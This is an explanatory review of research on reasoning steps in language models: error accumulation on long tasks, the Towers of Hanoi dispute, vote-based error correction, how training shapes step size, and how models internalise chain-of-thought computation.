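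The fitted values of *r* are still useful for comparing prompts. At a length of 1/√*r*, accuracy is about 60 per cent for most fitted values of *q*. That length rose from about 16 digits on ordinary addition to 32 with the prescribed method for DeepSeek-R1, and from about 16 to 24 for Flash.

Multiplication by a fixed four-digit number improved even more when the prompt had the model write numbers as polynomials, which label each digit with its place. The length Flash could handle rose from about 7 digits to 16, compared with about 11 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the gain to the labels, which they say focus attention on the right tokens. The new prompt also had the model write each column's total before carrying, so smaller steps may explain part of the gain.

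### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The Towers of Hanoi became the main test case for these explanations. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

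Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but almost always failed with eight or more. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed at some size, and as the puzzles approached that size, they began to write less reasoning even though they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

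A constant error rate per step cannot produce such a sudden collapse. If "nearly perfect" means 95 per cent success over 31 moves, the same step accuracy would give 66 per cent over 255 moves. The two-parameter formula gives about 1 per cent when *q* is 3, a value close to those Raju and Netrapalli found for this puzzle with other models. A steep collapse could therefore come from small errors building up, without the model losing a method it had on smaller puzzles.

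Another explanation is the length of the answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates about ten tokens per move, so eight disks need roughly 2,600 tokens and twelve need only about 41,000. It concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. It argues instead that models cut long lists short by choice, and cites outputs that give avoiding a long answer as the reason. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a similar explanation as widely held.

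*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached that limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure. This result rules out a hard token limit as the cause at these sizes, but not a learned tendency to avoid writing long lists, which would also fit the shorter reasoning near the collapse.

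Sinha and colleagues argue that the models have the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, but then fail to carry it out. One of the original experiments, by Shojaee and colleagues, supports this argument. When they put the solution algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same problem size. They found this surprising because finding a solution should take more computation than following one. But the prompt would add little if the models already had the algorithm.

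Raju and Netrapalli also supplied a rule, and shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy still declined along their curve, and fell to about 60 per cent after roughly 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for Flash and 115 for Pro.

Even when the model knows the rule, working out the next move may not be trivial. A list of moves records only what changed, so to find where each disk is, the model has to search a growing text for that disk's last move.

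Length alone doesn't explain some of the original results. Claude's first error came after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. In a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, it went wrong after about four moves. Each crossing has to keep certain people apart, so choosing a move may itself be hard. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are also rarer in training data.

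### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and started a new call for every move. Each call received the current position and returned one move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

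The model made an error on about one move in a thousand, and this rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks, so fresh calls avoided the decline in accuracy that occurs within a single long trace. But at 99.9 per cent step accuracy, the horizon formula gives an even chance of making only 693 moves without an error. For an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the error rate would have to be about one in 1.5 million.

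MAKER closed this gap by voting. It asked for the same move several times until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong one and the votes are independent, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead required, *k* | Success if *p* = 99% | Success if *p* = 99.9% |
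|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The votes were not fully independent, because the model was unusually likely to repeat its mistakes at certain positions. One move took 18 rounds to settle. To limit these repeated mistakes, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate had risen to about one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens.

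Voting also depends on asking for only a few moves per call, because two long answers count as votes for the same result only if every move matches. In the paper's cost formula, asking for *m* moves per call multiplies the cost by 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99 per cent accuracy, that is a factor of 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000.

Meyerson and colleagues gave the system a great deal of help. They decided in advance what counted as a step and put a complete strategy for any even number of disks in every prompt. They also gave the model the previous move. In a standard strategy of this kind, the player alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order and making the only legal move with another disk. The model can therefore tell from the previous move which of the two comes next, and it never has to look ahead, however many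 disks there are.

The success is therefore strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long procedure when other software maintains the state and corrects errors. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately excluded it. It also doesn't show which change mattered most, since MAKER used short contexts, explicit positions and voting together.

Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it lowers accuracy when a step is so hard that the model usually gives the same wrong answer. With *p* at 40 per cent and a required lead of three votes, the correct answer wins only 23 per cent of the time. Such a step needs a better decomposition, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether a feasible one can be found for every important problem. They have begun testing whether models can propose ways to split a task and vote on them, and report promising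 early results on multiplying large numbers.

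## How does training set the size of reasoning steps?

In the million-move Towers of Hanoi run, people decided what counted as one step. A language model working alone takes steps of whatever size its training made likely. Each stage of training affects that size differently, and none directly measures whether a step fits in one forward pass.

### Measuring a step

Researchers measure step size in tokens, in lines or paragraphs, in operations, or by a step's effect on the answer. These measures can disagree even on a short problem. Suppose a town has 684 people, grows by 25 per cent and then loses 40 per cent of its people. The first two solutions below are shortened from an example by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

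| Solution | Words and symbols | Sentences | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 684 × 1.25 = 855. 855 × 0.60 = 513. | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 684 × 0.25 = 171. 684 + 171 = 855. 855 × 0.4 = 342. 855 − 342 = 513. | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| The town starts with 684 people. It grows by 25 per cent, to 684 × 1.25 = 855. Then 40 per cent leave and 60 per cent stay, so 855 × 0.60 = 513 remain. | 35 | 3 | 2 |

The last solution is the longest, but it makes the same two calculations as the first. Only the middle solution splits the work into smaller operations.

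Counts of lines or numbered steps also depend on formatting, which training can change. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) trained several models on a teacher's medical reasoning. The share of traces with numbered steps fell from 68.2 to 11.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 2.6 to 13.4 per cent in Mistral 7B. A count of numbered steps could therefore suggest a change in step size even if only the layout had changed.

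*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how much a step raises the model's probability of the correct answer. A step earns credit only if it raises that probability above its previous high, so repeating a conclusion earns nothing. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses a related measure, the information that a step adds about the correct answer. A wrong step should add none, even if the final answer is right. This happened in 1.2 per cent of the paper's arithmetic samples.

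These measures can miss necessary steps. When a model works out the parity of 100 random bits, the running parity after 50 bits does not help predict the final answer. The measures would therefore give nearly all the credit to the last few steps, although the model needs every step. The credit also depends on the model, because one that can already answer directly gains little from any step.

### Gaps in human writing

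People wrote most pretraining text for readers who can fill gaps. If textbooks usually skip the line between two equations, a model trained on them is more likely to skip it too, whether or not it can do the missing work in one forward pass. Gaps can also make reasoning useful. In experiments by Prystawski and colleagues, a model used reasoning to connect facts that never appeared together in training.

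There is little direct evidence of how gaps in pretraining text affect step size, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested their effect in fine-tuning. The researchers deleted lines at random from worked solutions to mathematics problems, always keeping the last line, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. They tested it on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, every ten training steps. These are averages over the last ten of their 20 tests:

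| Lines deleted from each solution | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 36% |
| All but the last | 16% |

Deleting a line can force the model to do two operations in one step. Random deletion also gives the model no consistent rule for what to leave out, so it may do more harm than the gaps a human author would leave.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find and fill gaps in solutions. They applied it to NuminaMath, a large collection of solutions from competitions, examinations and online forums. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7 per cent on six mathematics tests after training on the expanded solutions, and 43.9 per cent after training on the originals. Some of the gain could come from the extra mathematics the gap-filling model supplied. To test this, the researchers had a version of the model insert steps at random places. Training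 on those solutions raised the average of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points when the filled gaps were ones the gap-filling model had found.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the difference. The smaller model scored 67.4 per cent on 500 MATH problems after training on the expanded solutions and 62.2 per cent after training on the originals. After 270 steps of reinforcement learning, these scores rose to 77.6 and 73.4 per cent.

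### Copying a teacher's steps

Fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a model to reproduce the step size of whoever wrote them. The author is often a larger model, in which case the method is called distillation. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions at six levels of detail, then trained smaller models on each level. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent:

| Student | Answer only | Level 1 (coarsest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (finest) |
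|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 3B | 4.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.2 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 |

The table only weakly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger students benefit from finer steps and that too much detail can overwhelm weaker ones. The coarsest solutions were the worst for all three students, but Gemma's results at the other five levels differ by about one point, similar to the variation between training runs. On the harder MATH problems, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 21.0 to 24.4 per cent with no clear trend.

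Finer solutions are also longer, so Chen and colleagues padded the coarsest ones with meaningless text until they were about as long as level 5. Gemma scored 47.6 per cent with the coarsest solutions, 46.6 per cent with the padded ones and 52.9 per cent with level 5. Since length alone did not help, the improvement came from the content of the finer solutions.

Longer solutions from a strong teacher can be too hard for a small student model to learn from. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse when the training data included even a little long reasoning.

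A student model learns only from the text its teacher shows. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate Gemini 3 Pro on website tasks. The student completed 41.5 per cent of its test tasks when the training examples included the teacher's visible reasoning, and 33.6 per cent when they did not. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget did not lengthen its visible reasoning, and the student then completed only 24.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that the teacher hid more of its thinking and showed a summary, which would leave the student with larger steps to learn. But that can't be the full explanation, because the student trained without any reasoning did better.

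*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) tries to recover smaller steps from a teacher model whose reasoning is hidden. The researchers get an answer and a list of brief steps from the teacher, then use follow-up questions to expand each step. They remove examples with unresolved contradictions and train the student on the expanded steps in the rest.

### Training a model to skip steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained models to take larger steps using shorter solutions that the models had written themselves. They began with complete solutions and added the instruction "Solve it in *n* steps" to each question, with *n* set to the actual number. They then repeated the following procedure five times:

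1. The model tries its training problems again, with instructions to use one or two fewer steps.
2. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer in fewer steps.
3. They add these to the original complete solutions and train a new model on the mixture.

They also trained a separate model on each mixture without instructions about the number of steps, to see what step size it would use.

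The first task was algebra: the model had to isolate one symbol in an equation written in unfamiliar symbols. A complete solution moves one symbol per line, while a shorter one moves several at once. At first, 8 per cent of the model's answers were right when it had to skip one step, and 3 per cent when it had to skip two. By the end, more than 90 per cent of its shortened solutions were right.

The other tasks were adding numbers and following a series of turns to find the final direction. On these tasks the models did not learn to skip steps unaided, so the researchers first supplied some shortened examples. They merged two columns into one step for addition, and for directions they left out pairs of turns that cancel, such as right then left.

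The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. In each cell, the first figure is for a model trained only on complete solutions and the second is for one trained on the mixture after five rounds:

| Task | Problems in the training range | Longer problems | Longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, accuracy | 99.9% → 99.8% | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Algebra, steps | 3.2 → 2.4 | 4.8 → 4.1 | 11.6 → 10.9 |
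| Addition, accuracy | 100% → 99.2% | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Addition, steps | 2.9 → 1.5 | 3.3 → 1.5 | 3.7 → 2.1 |
| Directions, accuracy | 100% → 100% | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |
| Directions, steps | 7.0 → 6.5 | 15.8 → 14.9 | 19.4 → 19.5 |

Training covered equations with up to seven variables, numbers with up to three digits, and up to ten turns. The longest problems had 10 to 14 variables, two numbers of four to seven digits, or 21 to 30 turns.

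Within the training range, the models used fewer steps with almost no loss of accuracy. A second model, phi-3-mini, did the same, and its accuracy on the longest problems rose by 7 to 11 points on each task. These gains are uncertain because results outside the training range varied a lot. Over three training runs on complete solutions, phi-3-mini's accuracy on the longest direction problems had a standard deviation of 18 points.

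Larger steps may have helped with longer sums because a model that adds several columns at once can reach the end of a longer number before it stops. Adding a number of four to seven digits one column at a time takes at least four steps, but Llama 2 wrote only 3.3 on average after training on complete solutions. It had probably learned to stop after about three columns, much as the model of Abbe and colleagues learned how long a trace should be. In one example of a larger step, phi-3-mini or Llama 2 adds 3,909 and 641 by adding the last digits first, then computing 90 + 64 + 1 = 155 in a single step.

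The complete solutions remained useful. When phi-3-mini trained only on shortened algebra solutions, it used fewer steps, but its accuracy on the longer problems was 93.7 per cent instead of 99.0. Extra training on complete solutions alone did not produce the same gains as mixing the two, so the improvement didn't come simply from training for longer.

The method worked much less well on GSM8K. After five rounds, the average number of steps on problems outside the training range fell from 6.5 to 5.8, and accuracy fell from 61.3 to 60.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues found frequent errors in the intermediate steps of the shortened solutions, and suggest that many of these problems need the complete chain.

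### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reward doesn't show which step caused success or failure. Training makes every step in a successful trace more likely, including unnecessary ones. It can still change step size indirectly. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' addition experiment, it moved the model towards about five additions per step.

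Reinforcement learning has made some models' reasoning traces longer and others' shorter. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew steadily longer during training, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's responses to programming problems became shorter. One possible reason is that the models' responses started at different lengths.

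*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that several training algorithms settled at a similar reasoning length for the same model and task. Reasoning was longer for harder tasks and shorter for stronger models. But the algorithm can matter too. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective* compared its own method with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, GRPO settled at 200 to 500 tokens, while the paper's method settled at roughly 120 to 180 with at least comparable accuracy.

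A model may also be able to write much shorter solutions than it usually does. In one training run in *ExpThink* (2026), the average response fell from about 8,000 to 6,300 tokens over 55 training steps. Meanwhile, the shortest correct response so far for each problem fell, on average, from about 5,500 to 1,000 tokens. This second figure exaggerates the change, because the minimum can only fall as the model makes more attempts, and some short answers may be lucky guesses.

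These token counts don't measure how much work each step does. A trace can grow because the model splits its calculations into more steps, tries more approaches or checks its results more often. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found a higher density of hypothesis generation in longer traces, which suggests that exploration accounts for part of the extra length.

### Penalising length

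Developers can also reward a model for being brief. The simplest method subtracts a penalty for each token. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes gentler versions, including penalties that are more lenient on long responses and penalties that change with the model's accuracy.

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, warn that a token penalty can eventually lead a model to drop its reasoning and write only the answer. They penalise paragraphs instead. The model answers each question four times, and *S** is the smallest number of paragraphs in any correct answer. A correct answer with *S* paragraphs then earns

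1 − 0.01 × (*S* − *S**)

so one with 20 more paragraphs than necessary earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing for being short. If all four answers are correct, however, they differ only in their number of paragraphs, and training favours the shortest even though the penalty is small.

During training, the model first removed redundant steps, then began putting several steps into one paragraph, which reduced the penalty without necessarily removing any work. The number of paragraphs kept falling while their average length rose. Wu, Cao and colleagues therefore ended training when the total length stopped falling.

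With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model used 67 per cent fewer tokens on 500 MATH problems and about 70 per cent fewer on AIME problems, and the researchers report no loss of accuracy. The AIME set has only 30 problems, however, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. The researchers also had a language model examine the traces, and it found fewer redundant paths after training. Much of the reduction probably came from dropping whole lines of exploration, which doesn't change the size of the remaining calculations.

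Other penalties have reduced accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trained a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of text, and applied a penalty only to correct answers so that the model would not give up early on hard questions. The model still sometimes learned to reason less, which lowered its accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization* divides the penalty among steps according to how much each raises the probability of the right answer. If the steps that raise it least receive most of the penalty, this could discourage tracking running values such as parities, which raise that probability only at the end.

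Trace length affects accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them and compared traces of different lengths for the same question. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct traces, and fell when traces were shorter or longer than that.

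### Removing words and merging operations

Evidence is mixed on whether words can be cut from a reasoning step without harm if the same intermediate results remain. In principle they should be safe to cut, because later passes can still read those results. But *C3oT* (2024) describes experiments by Jin and colleagues in which lengthening the steps of written reasoning improved performance considerably, even with no new information, and shortening them made it significantly worse, even when the key information was kept.

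This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' padding test, in which extra text did not help, but the kind of text may explain the difference. Unlike meaningless filler, restating part of a question puts the relevant numbers close together, which could make them easier to find.

Chen and colleagues also compared ordinary wording with a symbolic format. On GSM8K, symbols lowered accuracy from 53.4 to 47.1 per cent for Gemma 2B and from 62.3 to 58.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. These losses are about as large as the difference in accuracy between the coarsest and best levels of detail, though Chen and colleagues describe the effect of format on small models as minimal. The symbolic solutions may have divided the work into steps differently, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of wording.

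How a trace is shortened also matters. In the web experiments, the researchers cut off some of the teacher's reasoning after 500 or 250 characters. They think a student trained this way learns to stop in the middle of a thought, which may be worse than learning to act without written reasoning. *Compress-Distill* separates the effect of length from the effect of cutting a trace off by comparing compressed traces with original traces cut to the same number of tokens.

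Testing compression only on short problems could miss the harm from losing intermediate results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on swapped traces, which it places between real reasoning and meaningless filler. As the number of operations grew, these models' accuracy dropped sharply compared with that of models trained on correct traces. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (2024) found that worked examples with more steps helped only on problems that needed more than two steps.

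### Do models split harder operations more finely?

Models often write more on harder problems, but not always. *m2sv* (2026) had models match street photographs to maps, and measured difficulty by how long people took. Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew steadily longer with difficulty. Versions of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the task wrote traces of nearly the same length at every difficulty, even though training had made them more accurate.

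Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link between trace length and problem difficulty where they could measure difficulty exactly. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, with traces that recorded every operation of A*, a standard search algorithm. The model found a correct path in 80 per cent of new mazes of the same kind, and its traces were longer when A* needed more operations. On some other kinds of maze, this relationship disappeared. On open grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote up to its limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a path.

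Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how similar a problem is to the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. But their model failed on 95 per cent of open grids, so the result is weak evidence about models that can solve the problems they are given. The traces also recorded one search operation at a time, so a longer trace meant more steps of the same size. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would split a difficult operation across several steps.

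Trace length can distort other comparisons between easy and hard problems. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's internal vectors moved from the start of a trace to its end. Harder problems had more direct paths after the researchers corrected for length, but less direct paths before the correction.

Errors show more clearly where steps are too large. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used synthetic word problems designed to avoid difficult arithmetic. The model's most common mistake was starting to define a quantity before working out everything it depended on. Once the model has named the quantity, it can't erase the name, so it has to compute the missing values within the same step or get the answer wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gives a more anecdotal example. A person using the paper's diagnostic tool on a 97-step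 trace noticed that calculation steps contained a disproportionate share of the errors.

A direct test would give a model the same operation with harder inputs and count the intermediate results it writes. The test could check, for instance, whether the model writes out the digit products for 347 × 862 but not for 7 × 62. DeepSeek-R1 considered switching to digit-by-digit addition when it checked a long sum, but only after the larger step had gone wrong.

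## Can models learn to compute several steps without writing them?

Liu, Guo and colleagues trained models to leave out one or two steps of a solution. Internalisation goes further by training a model to compute inside its layers all the steps it used to write out. This has worked on multiplication problems that ordinary training could not teach a model to answer directly.

### Deleting the trace in stages

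Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call their method stepwise internalisation. They first train a model on complete worked solutions. They then delete tokens from the start of every solution, a few more in each epoch (one run through the training data), and continue training until only the question and answer remain. For 12 × 34, with all digits in reverse order, the training text changes as follows:

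| Tokens deleted | Question | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 × 43 | 84 + 063 | 804 |
| 1 | 21 × 43 | 4 + 063 | 804 |
| 3 | 21 × 43 | 063 | 804 |
| 5 | 21 × 43 | 3 | 804 |
| 6 | 21 × 43 | none | 804 |

After *t* training updates, the number of deleted tokens is

*s*(*t*) = ⌊Δ*t*/*T*⌋

where *T* is the number of updates in an epoch, Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch, and the brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8. Their trace for two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so deleting all of it takes about 31 epochs.

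Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and accuracy can collapse. Deng and colleagues try to prevent this in two ways. They reset the optimiser, which scales each update using a record of past gradients, because a deletion makes that record out of date. They also delete *o* extra tokens, where *o* is chosen at random with probability proportional to e^(−4*o*). This number is zero 98 per cent of the time, and otherwise the model gets some early practice at the next stage.

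On seven-digit numbers, the full method's accuracy briefly fell to zero and then recovered. When either measure was left out, accuracy did not recover. Training also failed when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per epoch. Even at 8 tokens per epoch, one of two runs on nine-digit numbers failed, and the two runs differed only in their random seed.

Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the first steps over many positions by doing them while it reads the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so the model would have to do them in the few positions between the end of the remaining trace and the answer.

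### Multiplication and word problems

Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on 808,000 examples for each length of number:

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the trace | Correct, full trace | Correct, ordinary direct training | Correct, after internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

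On nine-digit numbers, the internalised model answered 11 times as fast as the model that wrote the full trace. On 11-digit numbers, the method could not remove the whole trace. A model that still wrote part of it got more than 70 per cent of the answers right and was four times as fast as the model that wrote the full trace.

Twelve layers may be able to handle more than 11 digits. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who taught GPT-2 Small to directly multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing shorter and longer problems in its training data.

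Internalisation helped less on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

| Model | Full trace | Ordinary direct training | After internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

The method closed about 60 per cent of the gap between direct answers and full traces for GPT-2 Small, but only 7 per cent for Phi-3. Models probably find the steps in word problems harder to learn to do without writing them out because each problem needs its own sequence of calculations, while multiplication follows the same procedure every time.

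Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) used an earlier, more complicated method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. They started with a teacher model that wrote out its steps, and took one hidden vector from each of its layers, moving further along the written steps with each higher layer. A student model learned to answer from these vectors, and a third model, the emulator, learned to predict them from the question alone. The researchers then joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on final answers.

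With distillation, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got 97 per cent of four-digit products right but only 10 per cent of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, got 96 per cent of the five-digit products. Stepwise internalisation, a newer method, later raised GPT-2 Small's score on them to 95 per cent, so a shortage of layers did not explain its earlier failure. This method needs no teacher or emulator. It also lets the model use every position in the question for hidden reasoning, whereas distillation put all of that reasoning at the last position.

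### Inside a model that multiplies directly

Bai and colleagues used stepwise internalisation to train the two-layer model that got every four-digit product right. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products, deleting eight tokens of the written working per epoch, and it was perfect after 13 epochs. The network that failed with ordinary training got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, and did no better after 60 epochs.

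Bai and colleagues worked out how the successful model combines the digit products in each column. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number. Its output is a weighted average of the two digits' vectors, which later parts of the network can use to identify the pair. The model stores this average at the current position, and attention in the second layer collects the averages needed for each column from several such positions.

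Take the hundreds digit of 4,738 × 2,956. The model reads 8374 and 6592, and has already written 8 and 2. These are some of the positions it uses, following the attention pattern that Bai and colleagues found for this digit:

| Token at the position | Digit pairs stored there | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 6, first digit of the second number as written | 7 and 6 | 42 |
| 9, its third digit | 3 and 5, 8 and 9 | 15, 72 |
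| 8, first digit of the answer | 3 and 6, 8 and 5 | 18, 40 |

The first three products belong to the hundreds column and add up to 129. The other two belong to the tens column and largely determine the carry. Bai and colleagues are not certain where the model gets the remaining product, 8 × 6 = 48. This product usually matters less than the others, but here it raises the carry from 5 to 6, so the total is 135 and the model writes 5.

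The forward pass that writes this 5 therefore does only part of the computation. Passes at earlier positions, including some within the question, had already paired up the digits.

Two tests support this account. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit, the internalised model's predictions shifted for the answer digits that depend on it, while the ordinary model's often did not shift for those in the middle of the product. They could also read each column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from the internalised model's vectors than from the ordinary model's.

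They then made direct training work without any written trace. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added a loss term that penalised errors in predicting the column's total (135 in the example). The two-layer model reached 99 per cent accuracy. It learned the digits at both ends of the product first and digit 5 (counting from zero at the right) last. The researchers still had to know the right intermediate values and supply them in training, and they acknowledge that the remedy is specific to multiplication.

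The same two-layer network that had failed under the original training succeeded after either of two changes to that training. A model's failure to answer directly is therefore weak evidence that a step is too large for a forward pass, unless its training could have taught it the step.

### Proofs for parity

Parity is another function that a network can compute but has trouble learning directly. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use Kim and Suzuki's tree of paired parities, which has 5 levels for 32 relevant bits. They remove a whole level of written values at a time, so training takes 5 stages instead of the 31 it would take to remove one parity at a time. They replace each removed value with a blank, which leaves the model a position to compute it in.

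They prove that a five-layer transformer can learn the direct answer this way, with each layer computing one level. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the input's length.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for one layer. They need only one because their network has a more powerful fixed function built in. It computes whether any whole number is odd or even, so attention only has to add up the right bits, while the fixed function Huang and colleagues used finds the parity of only two bits. The number of layers a task needs therefore depends on how much one layer can do, and in a real model, training also has to teach what these fixed functions provide.

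### Where internalisation stops

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the number of layers is the main limit on hidden reasoning. It describes a five-step task in which intermediate results appeared in some layers but the final result never appeared, because the model had too few layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, this depended on the task. They trained transformers to simulate counters that add each input to a running count and reset to zero at *n*. With four layers and 15 to 25 inputs, direct training failed, while internalisation often succeeded. In some runs a single layer was enough. At a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, and 25-layer networks did poorly despite having a layer for each step.

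This works well for a counter because the model can add all the inputs at once and then compute the remainder. A chain of facts stored in the model's weights is harder to shorten because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, so depth is more likely to be the limit.

Counters with a prime *n* (11 and 13) were harder to internalise than those with an *n* of 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this is because a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For example, it can work out a count up to 12 from one count up to 3 and another up to 4. In their construction, the width of the feed-forward network grows with 3 + 4 = 7 for a count up to 12, but with 11 for a count up to 11. This explanation is incomplete at best, because 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split like this. The construction therefore needs more width for 16 than for 13, even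 though 16 was easier to internalise.

Unfamiliar inputs are a larger problem. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested models on inputs with unusually high or low totals, the models that wrote every count stayed accurate, or nearly so. Internalised models often did not, and in two runs plotted in the paper, their accuracy on such inputs fell steadily as the trace got shorter.

The likely cause is the size of the new step. If a counter with *n* = 7 receives 25 random inputs from 0 to 6, their total averages 75 and lies between 55 and 95 about 95 per cent of the time. A model that works from the total therefore has almost no practice with a total of 130, while a model that writes each count only ever adds two numbers below 7. Tsilivis and colleagues define internalisation as giving the same answer as the written procedure on every input, and acknowledge that these models do not meet this definition.

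Similar doubts apply to other kinds of hidden reasoning. According to Tsilivis and colleagues, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found that internalised reasoning can overfit to specific patterns. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), transformers learned to combine stored facts without writing out the steps, but only when training continued long after they had fitted the training data. Even then, in unfamiliar cases they could compare two facts but not reliably chain them.

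A model can learn to answer directly without losing the ability to write out its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single model on traces of every length, each with a hint that stated its length, and it learned to do both. If the model or its user could recognise unusual inputs, the model could write out its steps for those.

### Passing on vectors instead of words

Stepwise internalisation doesn't change the number of layers in a model. Other methods send hidden results back through the layers. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", the vector from the last layer becomes the next input, in place of a word. A looped transformer sends the vectors at every position through the same layers again.

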